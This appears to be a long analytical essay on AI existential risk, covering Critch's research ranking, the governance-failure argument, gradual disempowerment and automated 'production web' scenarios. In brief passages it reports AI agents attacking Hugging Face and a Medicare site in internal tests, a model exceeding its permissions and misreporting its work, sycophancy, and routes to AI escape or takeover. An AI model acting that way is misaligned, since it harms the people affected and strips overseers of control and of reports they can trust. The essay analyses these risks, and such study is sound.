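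Critch gave robustness and preference learning low ratings because companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on them. An unreliable product is hard to sell, and knowing what customers want helps a company design products and target advertising. He thought progress in either area would mostly speed up the release of powerful systems and leave governments less time to agree on treaties governing their use. He applied the same objection to alignment research in general. He still considered these subjects worth learning about and rated their educational value higher.

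Fairness, interpretability and accountability got higher ratings because they could make it easier to regulate AI. Suppose the public wants companies to explain automated decisions. If nobody knows how, companies can say it is impossible, and lawmakers may hesitate to require it. A published method that works would make that excuse much weaker. Critch called such public pressures "governance demands", and thought computer scientists could help most by anticipating them and showing that companies could meet them. He added that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

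He also hoped that interpretability would help rival countries understand each other's AI systems well enough to cooperate. On accountability, he compared AI companies with drug companies, which generally need authorisation to develop synthetic viruses and must follow safety procedures that outsiders inspect. In 2020, an AI company could develop almost any algorithm in-house without comparable rules.

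### The replies to Critch

In the comments, Christiano disputed the claim that better robustness would only bring release dates forward. Critch was assuming something like a fixed standard. If a company releases a system once it gets 99% of tasks right, better research lets it reach 99% sooner, and the public gets a system with the same error rate. Christiano thought companies would more likely weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so if reliability became easier to achieve, they would choose more of it and release safer systems. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in deciding when to release a technology that he could treat it as roughly the only factor.

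Besides defending alignment work in general, Christiano objected to Critch's claim that using aligned AI to make the world safer came close to taking over the world. He answered that aligned systems could also help people negotiate and draft agreements.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used Critch's own argument against the low ratings. He argued that most public demands on AI will be for something vague, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, developers have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does in new situations. The last two steps depend on robustness and on methods closely related to preference learning. Shah's example was a rule that chatbots should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. A commenter, Nisan, similarly argued that better alignment techniques would support the demand that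 companies not sell products that do things nobody wants.

The best objection to the ranking is that if methods are valuable because they help make rules feasible, Critch can't dismiss the methods that developers would need to follow those rules. He could argue that companies will develop them anyway, but that depends on whether they have a commercial incentive to produce the particular behaviour a rule requires.

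Another researcher, Daniel Filan, worried about which demands for accountability would succeed, since established companies can influence regulators to go easy on them and keep out competitors. The resulting rules can be unjust or useless. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. But he thought that even imperfect rules, such as the European Union's data protection law, were valuable because they established that governments could regulate how technology companies use data, and lawmakers could improve the rules later.

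Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that regulation needed new techniques. Makers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, have to document how they develop and test them. Regulators can inspect the records and keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Governments could impose the same duties on developers of other powerful AI systems without waiting for progress in interpretability, fairness or accountability research. Holtman therefore rated all three lower than Critch did, and gave a higher rating to research on problems that law and organisation cannot solve.

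### How the ranking has held up

Critch correctly predicted in 2020 that preference learning would attract commercial interest and take off in the following two decades. Two years later, OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human preferences, which made the model much more useful to ordinary people and helped start a race to release similar products. Many researchers had pursued preference learning for safety reasons, but it also sped up deployment.

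But his rating of 1/10 looks too low, because commercial incentives address only part of the problem. Customers quickly notice when a model gives up on a task, and GPT-6.1 Astra improved in that respect. They are less likely to notice when a model exceeds its permissions or misreports its work, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on both. In the 2024 data, more capable models gave preferred answers more often and were more sycophantic. Training a model to please people can therefore leave some alignment problems unsolved and may make others worse.

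The decision to shelve the model also bears on the dispute over release standards. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like the fixed standard Critch had in mind. Better alignment methods would probably have sped up deployment by allowing OpenAI to release a more capable model in October. But Jain also described a trade-off between safety and other qualities, as Christiano would expect. And a company with a lower standard might have released GPT-6.1 Astra as it was, in which case better alignment methods would have directly protected its users.

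The laws passed since 2020 mostly support Holtman. New York City's bias audits compare how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups, a comparison that US employment regulators have used since the 1970s. Illinois requires safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, none of which needed a scientific breakthrough. Later events also support Critch's comparison with drug companies, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare website were running in internal tests.

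Where these laws are weak, though, a lack of technical methods is part of the reason. An Illinois auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but nobody can yet examine a powerful model and certify that it has no dangerous aims, so lawmakers can't sensibly require such a test. Interpretability research might eventually provide one, which justifies a high rating, but so far it has been better at removing a known bias than at finding unknown intentions. Critch's hope that it would help rival countries trust each other's systems remains largely untested.

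Projects within a field can also differ greatly, which a ranking by field doesn't show. One team might use preference learning to make a chatbot's answers more pleasing, and another might use it to train an agent to admit that it skipped a safety check. Companies will pay for the first project without encouragement. The second could help regulators require honest reports from AI agents, which is the kind of benefit Critch wanted, but both projects get 1/10 in his table.

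## The argument that governance failures can become existential

Critch gave high ratings to research that would help people govern AI. Those ratings depend on the third claim in ARCHES, that bad governance could endanger humanity. Critch and Krueger supported that claim in a single sentence comparing AI with human institutions, and did not explain the steps from the comparison to the claim.

A limited version of the argument is convincing, but it needs an extra premise to show a risk of extinction, and it applies to far fewer injustices than the original wording suggests.

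### The argument step by step

The reasoning can be reconstructed as four premises:

1. AI becomes powerful enough to affect everyone.
2. Its effects then depend on how society governs the people who control it.
3. Unfair, secret or unaccountable governance leads to serious errors or abuses.
4. Some of these are too large or too fast for anyone to correct.

Therefore, ethical failures in governing AI can threaten human survival.

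The premise about errors and abuses has the most evidence, including the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. The premise about power is a prediction that evidence from present systems only partly supports. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think the chance of extinction is tiny.

The conclusion also does not follow directly, because a mistake that nobody can correct does not necessarily kill anyone. If a government used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, that would be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, but people would survive it.

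Elsewhere in ARCHES, Critch and Krueger fill the gap with what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. An AI system that was transforming the Earth and could not be stopped could therefore push any of many conditions outside the range people can tolerate, without harming the machines. Critch and Krueger compare the result to an arbitrarily chosen planet, which would almost certainly be deadly to people.

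The comparison exaggerates the danger, since nobody builds AI arbitrarily. Companies make systems that people want, including people's desire for breathable air. Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they don't try to estimate it. Their argument is more persuasive about side effects, such as pollution from a largely automated economy, because these can happen even if no customer wants them.

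### The analogy with human institutions

The Soviet nuclear industry shows how a badly governed institution can endanger the public. In 1983, tests at a plant in Lithuania revealed that lowering the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers told other plants about the flaw and promised operating restrictions, but never imposed them. Nobody made the danger clear to the operators at Chernobyl. When those operators pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986, the reactor exploded within seconds. The authorities took about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearest town, and announced the accident only after monitors in Sweden detected the fallout.

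At Chernobyl, secrecy about a known reactor fault led to a disaster that was too fast to stop, as one would expect from the argument about AI. But the disaster killed only a tiny fraction of humanity, people outside the Soviet system noticed it, and engineers later modified the remaining reactors of the same type. Human institutions have often failed disastrously, and each time other people have survived to investigate and rebuild. History is therefore much stronger evidence that badly governed AI will endanger many people than that it will endanger everyone.

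In other respects, AI could be more dangerous than any institution. A government that wants to carry out an unjust policy needs officials, police officers and soldiers, some of whom may refuse, resign or leak documents. If AI systems did these jobs, that check would disappear. The people who run an institution also need breathable air and safe food, so they share at least some of the danger they create. The Human Fragility Argument implies that machines, which need neither, would not share that danger.

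Researchers also disagree about how safely organisations can manage hazardous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that serious accidents are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, where trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Other researchers have studied organisations that manage such technology for decades without a major accident. Critch and Krueger cite both views and ask whether anyone could keep up such a record forever with an unstoppable AI system. A few decades without a major accident are weak evidence that anyone could.

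Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, is more hopeful about learning from established industries. Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals all build in backups, monitor continuously to catch and correct problems, and update their rules as evidence accumulates. She thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as an exception to this history. But these industries developed many of their rules after fatal accidents, and people could not do the same after extinction.

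AI companies may also fail to adopt the methods that work. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use the idea of an arms race to discard risk limits established in the nuclear age. It also argues that the field has redefined terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) so that they no longer guarantee much. If that is right, competition can weaken governance even when everyone knows what good governance requires.

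### Direct causes and risk factors

A governance failure can cause a catastrophe directly or make one more likely. A government would cause one directly if it ignored clear warnings and approved a system that then killed everyone. Secrecy in AI laboratories would usually only make a catastrophe more likely, because fewer people could spot a fatal mistake.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord called anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe an existential risk factor. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* gives his term for the opposite, an existential security factor. Ord took the idea from global health research, which counts deaths from diseases such as cancer and heart disease but also estimates how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to many diseases. His main example of a risk factor is war between great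 powers. He has suggested that eliminating it might remove as much as a tenth of the existential risk this century, which he puts at about one in six, for a reduction of up to about 1.7 percentage points.

ARCHES similarly distinguishes the direct routes by which an unsurvivable AI system could come into use from the hazardous social conditions, such as a race between developers, that make those routes more likely. Critch and Krueger list five direct routes. The system's developers might not realise that it is unstoppable, or that it is misaligned. It might escape or be stolen, or the developers might release it deliberately. Several groups might also produce it together without intending to, for instance if one group's system finds another group's published algorithm and uses it to gain a crucial ability.

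Most governance failures are background conditions, but the accidental combination is an exception, because the lack of anyone in charge is part of the cause. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he expected humanity to die from this sort of failure, and compared it to a patient getting a huge bill because nobody checked that her insurance covered the appointment. Any of the clinic, the doctor, the insurer or the patient could have checked. None of them wanted the outcome, and each can reasonably blame the others.

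An invented example shows how much a risk factor could matter. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year under good governance and 0.3% under bad governance. If the yearly risk *r* stays constant, the risk over a century is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^100

| Governance (invented figures) | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Bad for 20 years, then good | 0.3%, then 0.1% | 13% |
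| Bad throughout | 0.3% | 26% |

A single decision with an 18% chance of killing everyone, added to the lower yearly risk, would also raise the total to 26%. A century of bad governance could therefore be as dangerous as that decision, even though each year would have a 99.7% chance of passing without catastrophe. Fixing the governance after 20 years would avoid more than three-quarters of the added risk, so it matters a great deal whether people can still fix it.

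Nobody has measured these rates. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns readers to examine the pathways and assumptions behind precise-looking estimates of catastrophe. The main assumption here is that bad governance triples the yearly risk. If bad governance raised it only from 0.1% to 0.11%, the risk over a century would be 10.4%, less than a percentage point higher than under good governance.

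### Whether societies can correct mistakes in time

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will change society faster than people can respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the development and adoption of useful applications, and expect the effects on society to take decades. People would have time to adapt, and a growing share of their work would consist of controlling AI. They compare accidents involving civilian AI to accidents at nuclear power plants, which hurt people nearby and provoked a backlash in many countries, rather than to nuclear weapons, which countries raced to build.

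*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a similar argument about extinction. AI depends on people for electricity, chips, raw materials and repairs. Before AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mines, factories, power plants and shipping, and each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene.

Societies have corrected some large mistakes. *We are fighting a shared battle* points to past limits on corporate power, including the break-up of monopolies in the United States. Critch and Krueger's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed on it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. The damage to the ozone layer was still reversible after that delay, but some other harms would not be. A society can correct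 a mistake only if it notices the problem, decides what to do and acts before the damage becomes permanent.

Critch and Krueger contrast the treaty with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms helped send US share prices into a plunge. The crash is evidence for both sides. It happened too fast for a committee to respond, but an automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. People can correct very fast errors if they have installed safeguards beforehand and the harm is reversible, unlike the harm from an outbreak of an engineered disease.

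AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe by controlling it without aligning it. But even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, that would be only partly reassuring, because AI can do harm without being widely adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and a pathogen designed with AI could spread to countries where hardly anyone uses AI.

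Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident about society's preparations. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026). In the debate that followed, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the predictions of extinction but argued that policymakers were drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks.

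Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was pandemics. In 2019, a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. Since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on preparedness, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the underlying problem is that voters reward politicians for spending on relief after a disaster rather than on preventing one.

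This weakens their objection, because if governments neglect a well-understood danger after so many warnings, more time won't necessarily lead to better protection. It doesn't make extinction likely, since humanity survived Covid. But the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe will help only if somebody has the authority to intervene and is willing to use it. That depends on governance, so the checkpoints are not a separate reason for comfort.

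### If nobody can control the AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object from the opposite direction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without really understanding them and cannot reliably choose the systems' aims. In their view, a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, so making a company fair, open and accountable would not prevent the catastrophe.

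This contradicts the premise that AI's effects depend on how society governs the people who control it, because nobody would control the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the argument, for nearly the opposite reason. They accept the premise, since they regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, but doubt that the errors would come too fast to correct.

Yudkowsky also wants to keep extinction separate from issues such as fair lending. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) quotes him as saying "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". That is good advice for engineers, because a method that makes a loan model treat applicants equally may be useless against a system that resists shutdown.

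But deciding whether to build such a system is also a matter of governance. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban, which would need laws, inspections and a way to deal with violations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how governance failures would make losing control more likely. Racing leaves developers less time for caution, alignment research and noticing signs of danger. If systems that can help with AI research spread widely, more groups can build advanced AI, and a coordinated pause becomes harder.

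Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds a superintelligence too early, and that good governance would reduce it to 10%. The table shows the resulting risk of extinction under two views of how hard such a system would be to control.

| Chance that the system kills everyone, if built (invented figures) | Risk with bad governance | Risk with good governance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
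| 90% | 45% | 9% |

Good governance lowers the risk by 4 percentage points in the first row and 36 in the second. So the harder AI is to control, the more it matters who can stop people from building it. However, this argument supports only some kinds of governance, such as inspectors who can detect a secret training run. An annual audit for racial bias would not lower this risk.

The technologist Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI and warns that the controls others propose on AI development are themselves "a risk factor for totalitarianism or concentration of power". He prefers many competing systems that people can use to check one another. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares depends largely on how likely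 uncontrollable AI is.

A country can make competing companies' cars follow the same rules, but, as Critch pointed out, no central regulator can do the same for AI systems worldwide. Nick Bostrom calls a world without effective global governance and preventive policing the "semi-anarchic default condition". According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, he considers it important to leave that condition. But an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous developer might also be able to make its own rule permanent. An institution set up to prevent extinction would therefore need courts, elections or rival powers that could overrule it.

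### Whether the argument makes every political issue existential

Most injustice does not threaten humanity's survival. The Dutch tax authority ruined thousands of families, but this did not make extinction more likely. Supporters of the argument can accept this, because the argument requires only that *some* governance failures be existential. They should also avoid defending every reform as a way of saving humanity. The parents deserve compensation because the state wronged them, whether or not their case has any connection with extinction.

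A more serious worry is that the argument could turn any political issue into an existential one, and a category that broad would not help anyone decide what to work on. Poor schools, for example, might produce voters who choose bad leaders, who then govern AI badly. One could even define a risk factor as large as all existential risks combined, such as society's failure to take them seriously.

Multiplying small effects by huge stakes makes this worse. If some minor injustice raised the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.1001%, it would add about 0.009 percentage points to the risk over a century, or roughly 720,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Nobody could detect an effect that small, even though the number of deaths sounds decisive. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely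 his existence, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

It may even be unclear whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. Ord gave global economic stagnation as an easy example of a risk factor, since it puts societies under stress. But stagnation might also delay dangerous technologies and leave more time to prepare for them.

The argument is more useful if its supporters must name a decision about a dangerous system that a governance failure would make worse, and explain why people could not repair the damage afterwards. The placements below are judgements.

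| Governance failure | Decision it affects | Could people repair the damage? | Link to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer ignores bias in a hiring tool | Whom to hire | Partly, by fixing the tool and compensating applicants | Very weak |
| A developer hides tests showing that its model can help make pathogens | Whether to release the model | Not fully, once an outbreak has spread | Plausible risk factor |
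| Rival governments fail to agree on limits for superintelligence | Whether to build it | Probably not, if it escapes control | Strong risk factor, or part of the direct cause |
| A ruler replaces disobedient officials and soldiers with AI | Who controls the state | Perhaps not | Possible permanent tyranny, but not extinction |

Two versions of the argument fail this test. The first, that bad governance might somehow contribute to extinction, is true but too vague to tell us much. There is little evidence for the second, that today's unfair lending or hiring systems are leading towards extinction.

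The defensible version of the argument is that if AI systems become able to do irreversible harm on a global scale, governance failures will raise the existential risk when they hide that danger, reward developers for ignoring it or leave nobody able to stop them. The size of the increase is unknown. This version supports work on transparency and accountability more strongly than work on fairness between groups, which matters for human survival mainly when unfairness drives a competitive race or silences people who could have warned of the danger.

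## How ordinary harms might add up to a permanent loss

Governance failures threaten humanity's future only if nobody can undo the damage, and people can still repair most of the harm that AI does today. Researchers have proposed several ways the damage could become permanent. Many small harms could weaken society until it collapses, or institutions could stop needing people and so stop serving them. Automated companies could do damage for which nobody is responsible, or a small group could use AI to seize power and keep it.

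The seizure of power is the best-supported route to permanent loss, because people have often attempted it and AI would remove some of the obstacles that stopped them. A collapse from many small harms is the route most closely linked to present problems, but there is little reason to think it would be permanent.

### Small harms that weaken society

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligence taking control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up.

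She uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a network affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads, grows through feedback and may push the whole system past a threshold. A simple model shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose each failure in a network of banks, power stations and software causes *m* further failures on average. If *m* is below 1, a single failure leads on average to this many in total:

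1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

Suppose each failure in a network of connected systems causes *m* others on average. One initial failure then leads to an average total of 2 failures, including the first, when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *m* passes 1, failures in a large network can keep spreading. Small increases in how much the systems depend on each other could therefore do little visible harm for years and then a great deal.

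Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a fictional scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm". Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

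The trigger in her story is a problem for her argument. Her definition allows a modest shock to bring society down, but losing the power grids on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The story is more convincing about how weak institutions could worsen a catastrophe than about how small harms could cause one.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid showed. That explains why a collapse could be worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. Something would have to prevent the survivors from rebuilding for centuries, and it isn't clear what that would be in her scenario unless the wars at the end were extraordinarily destructive.

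Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that such scenarios leave out people fighting back. He says they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, though she says little about who would bring them about. There are already small examples of restraint, such as OpenAI pausing some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

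Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička compares fear of AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists.

Disinformation, spyware and breaches of household devices already cause harm, but that doesn't show the harm is accumulating. If it is, later shocks should do more damage than earlier ones of similar size and take longer to repair. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring bodies in different sectors to share data about such patterns, as financial regulators do. Her hypothesis would look much weaker if societies recovered faster from power cuts, cyberattacks and market crashes as their use of AI grew.

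### A map from today's AI to other dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They trace how AI of the kind that existed in 2022 could make other recognised existential risks more likely, without trying to show that AI's ordinary harms could destroy civilisation by themselves. The table simplifies their causal map.

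| Effect of AI | What might follow | Existential risk it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| States race to lead in AI | Developers neglect safety, and governments neglect other dangers | Misaligned advanced AI, and others indirectly |
| Tension between great powers grows | States have more reason to build or use weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear war and engineered pandemics |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse AI | They design more dangerous pathogens | Engineered pandemics |
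| Algorithms promote misinformation | People distrust institutions and ignore public health advice | Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war |
| Technology companies gain political influence | Governments regulate them less effectively | Many, indirectly |
| States use AI for surveillance | Citizens lose the power to resist | Permanent repressive rule |
| Companies train large models | Greenhouse gas emissions rise | Climate change |

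In most of these paths, a nuclear war or pandemic would do the lasting damage, so there is no need to explain why an AI harm would be irreversible. Some early steps have already happened. For example, false claims about vaccines spread on social media during Covid, and similar claims could cause many more deaths in a deadlier pandemic.

But the arrows on the map don't show how large each effect is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, less than a hundred-millionth of the world's yearly emissions. AI companies use far more energy now, but the arrow would look the same for a small effect as for a large one. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as help in responding to these dangers, so the map can't show whether AI makes humanity less safe overall.

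Researchers have tested part of the path that runs through social media. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months. They found no significant change in political polarisation. A later experiment on X found that showing people fewer hostile political posts improved their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment could measure how algorithms affect a whole society over decades, but the results don't support treating this path as established.

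### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence over economies, cultures and states without a collapse or an AI system plotting to take over. It argues that these institutions serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people to function. That need is easy to overlook because it has always been there, but AI could remove it by doing nearly all human work better or more cheaply.

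Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI replaced most workers, companies would have less reason to make what people want. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Students and employers who expected automation might also stop investing in skills that AI could soon have, which would make people easier to replace.

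The paper distinguishes losing influence (relative disempowerment) from losing the means to live (absolute disempowerment). Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of spending falls from 100% to 5%. They are five times richer on average, but they now direct very little of the economy. If AI companies' demand also makes land 20 times more expensive, people can afford only a quarter as much land as before. A booming economy could therefore hide a shortage of things people need.

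Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that killed off its followers would usually disappear with them, but one that AI systems create and spread could survive. Sydney, the moody, sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023, is a small early example of a pattern spreading through machines. Users' posts and news stories about it ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could make one of Meta's Llama models behave similarly.

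States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state to countries that can ignore their citizens because they live off oil revenue. AI could also let a government predict protests and stop them before they become large enough to matter.

Problems in one area can make solutions in another less reliable. If people lost their wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for money at a time when it no longer depended on them for taxes. The government could also regulate harmful AI-made media, but this would give it more control over what people believe. Giving voters more power over the government would help only if AI-made media hadn't already manipulated them. The loss could become permanent because people would lose several ways of resisting at once, including strikes,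 withholding taxes and revolt. They would normally need some of these to recover the others.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says that social media algorithms have already proved able to radicalise politics and shift elections, which is a stronger claim than the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) starts with the economy instead. It describes a chain in which AI becomes capable and widely used, and people lose their jobs and can't afford to survive. It concludes that, because no single system causes the harm, much of the protection has to come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

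The historical evidence is mixed on whether institutions treat people well because they need them. Many oil-rich states are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Slave owners depended on slaves and treated them terribly. Rich democracies pay generous pensions to people who no longer work, but pensioners still vote and have working relatives, so their position is stronger than that of a population in which hardly anyone works.

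Workers who lose their jobs to AI suffer an early form of this harm. People who let chatbots make their decisions may suffer another, which *Who's in Charge?* (2026) calls situational disempowerment. The paper distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI systems alone. If so, losing work to a colleague who uses AI may be an earlier warning sign than losing it to an AI system alone.

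### Whether everyone would lose power

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that people would still own companies, land and shares after human wages disappeared. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. Even if they did, developers could make so many copies that pay fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. A few people would become enormously rich, but humanity as a whole would not lose its wealth to machines.

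The author also doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose control if their AI advisers were truthful, because the advisers would warn them and the leaders are few enough to negotiate with one another. The author estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

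This is a strong objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but someone with no job, no shares and no influence over the government would be little better off with a few billionaires still in charge. The post accepts that most people could end up in this position without anyone deliberately seizing power.

It also describes a scenario in which the owners lose. About 20 leading AI companies and several political blocs compete. People who give their AI systems more freedom get ahead of those who don't, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that an AI system's own aims deserve resources. Handing over more control gives each person an advantage over others but shrinks humanity's total share. This is possible, but the author finds it less convincing than a deliberate grab for power.

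*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people would also keep some legal powers if AI-run companies controlled much of the economy, since they could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that people's bargaining position is strong enough only while what AI would lose by doing without them, plus what it would lose by fighting them, exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 10% of the economy's output, and AI would lose 8% by doing without them and 5% by fighting them. They are safe, because the total of 13% exceeds 10%. Once AI can replace them without loss, only the 5% remains, which is less than they need.

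The paper assumes an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them, so successful alignment would avoid the problem. It also accepts that laws would protect people who had lost their leverage, as long as those laws still bound AI. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such laws could last.

Keeping those laws doesn't have to mean that people supervise every decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient, for example, can refuse an operation even though she can't direct the surgeon's hands. On this view, the important thing is that people can still refuse AI's decisions and change course.

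If labour's share of income fell sharply in several countries and their citizens kept their rights and their influence over policy for decades, that would be strong evidence against gradual disempowerment. The United States can't yet provide this evidence, because labour's share there has stayed steady at 60% through more than a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. The Alignment Forum post argues for putting off most work on the problem until it starts to appear, because people will then understand it better and have better AI to help. Waiting makes sense only if people notice the problem while they still have the power to respond.

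### Harm with nobody in charge

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to whole societies by who is responsible for the AI involved and what they intended.

| Type of harm | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group created or controls the technology |
| Bigger than expected | Creators who expected little effect on society, as with an accidental leak from a laboratory |
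| Worse than expected | Creators who expected a large effect but not a harmful one |
| Wilful indifference | Creators who foresaw the harm as a side effect and went ahead anyway |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals who intended the harm |
| State weaponisation | Governments that intended the harm |

The first row includes the 2010 flash crash, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted badly. Critch and Russell also invent an example close to present harms, in which employers use a public algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, and because unemployment predicts theft, they arrest more unemployed people. The algorithm learns from the arrests and rates similar people as even riskier. No one designed this cycle, and each employer and police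 officer controls only a small part of it.

Critch's "production web" extends the idea to all of humanity. In the version he wrote with Russell, companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work, and similar tools soon replace engineers and even some chief executives. Goods become cheaper, most people who lose their jobs get generous payments, and life improves in almost every country. Companies that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices and mostly fail.

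Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they can make deals faster. Eventually, a group of them in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing can produce everything it needs without outside help. Their software learned its aims by imitating business leaders, so it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Regulators and even the companies' own boards can't work out what the companies are doing. People agree that the companies are harmful only after they have come to depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

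A small competitive advantage could be enough to start this process. Suppose human-run and automated companies start with equal sales, but sales grow 5% a year at the human-run companies and 10% at the automated ones. After 30 years, the human-run companies have about 20% of the market. A rule that made every company wait for human approval would remove the advantage, but countries without the rule would attract the faster companies.

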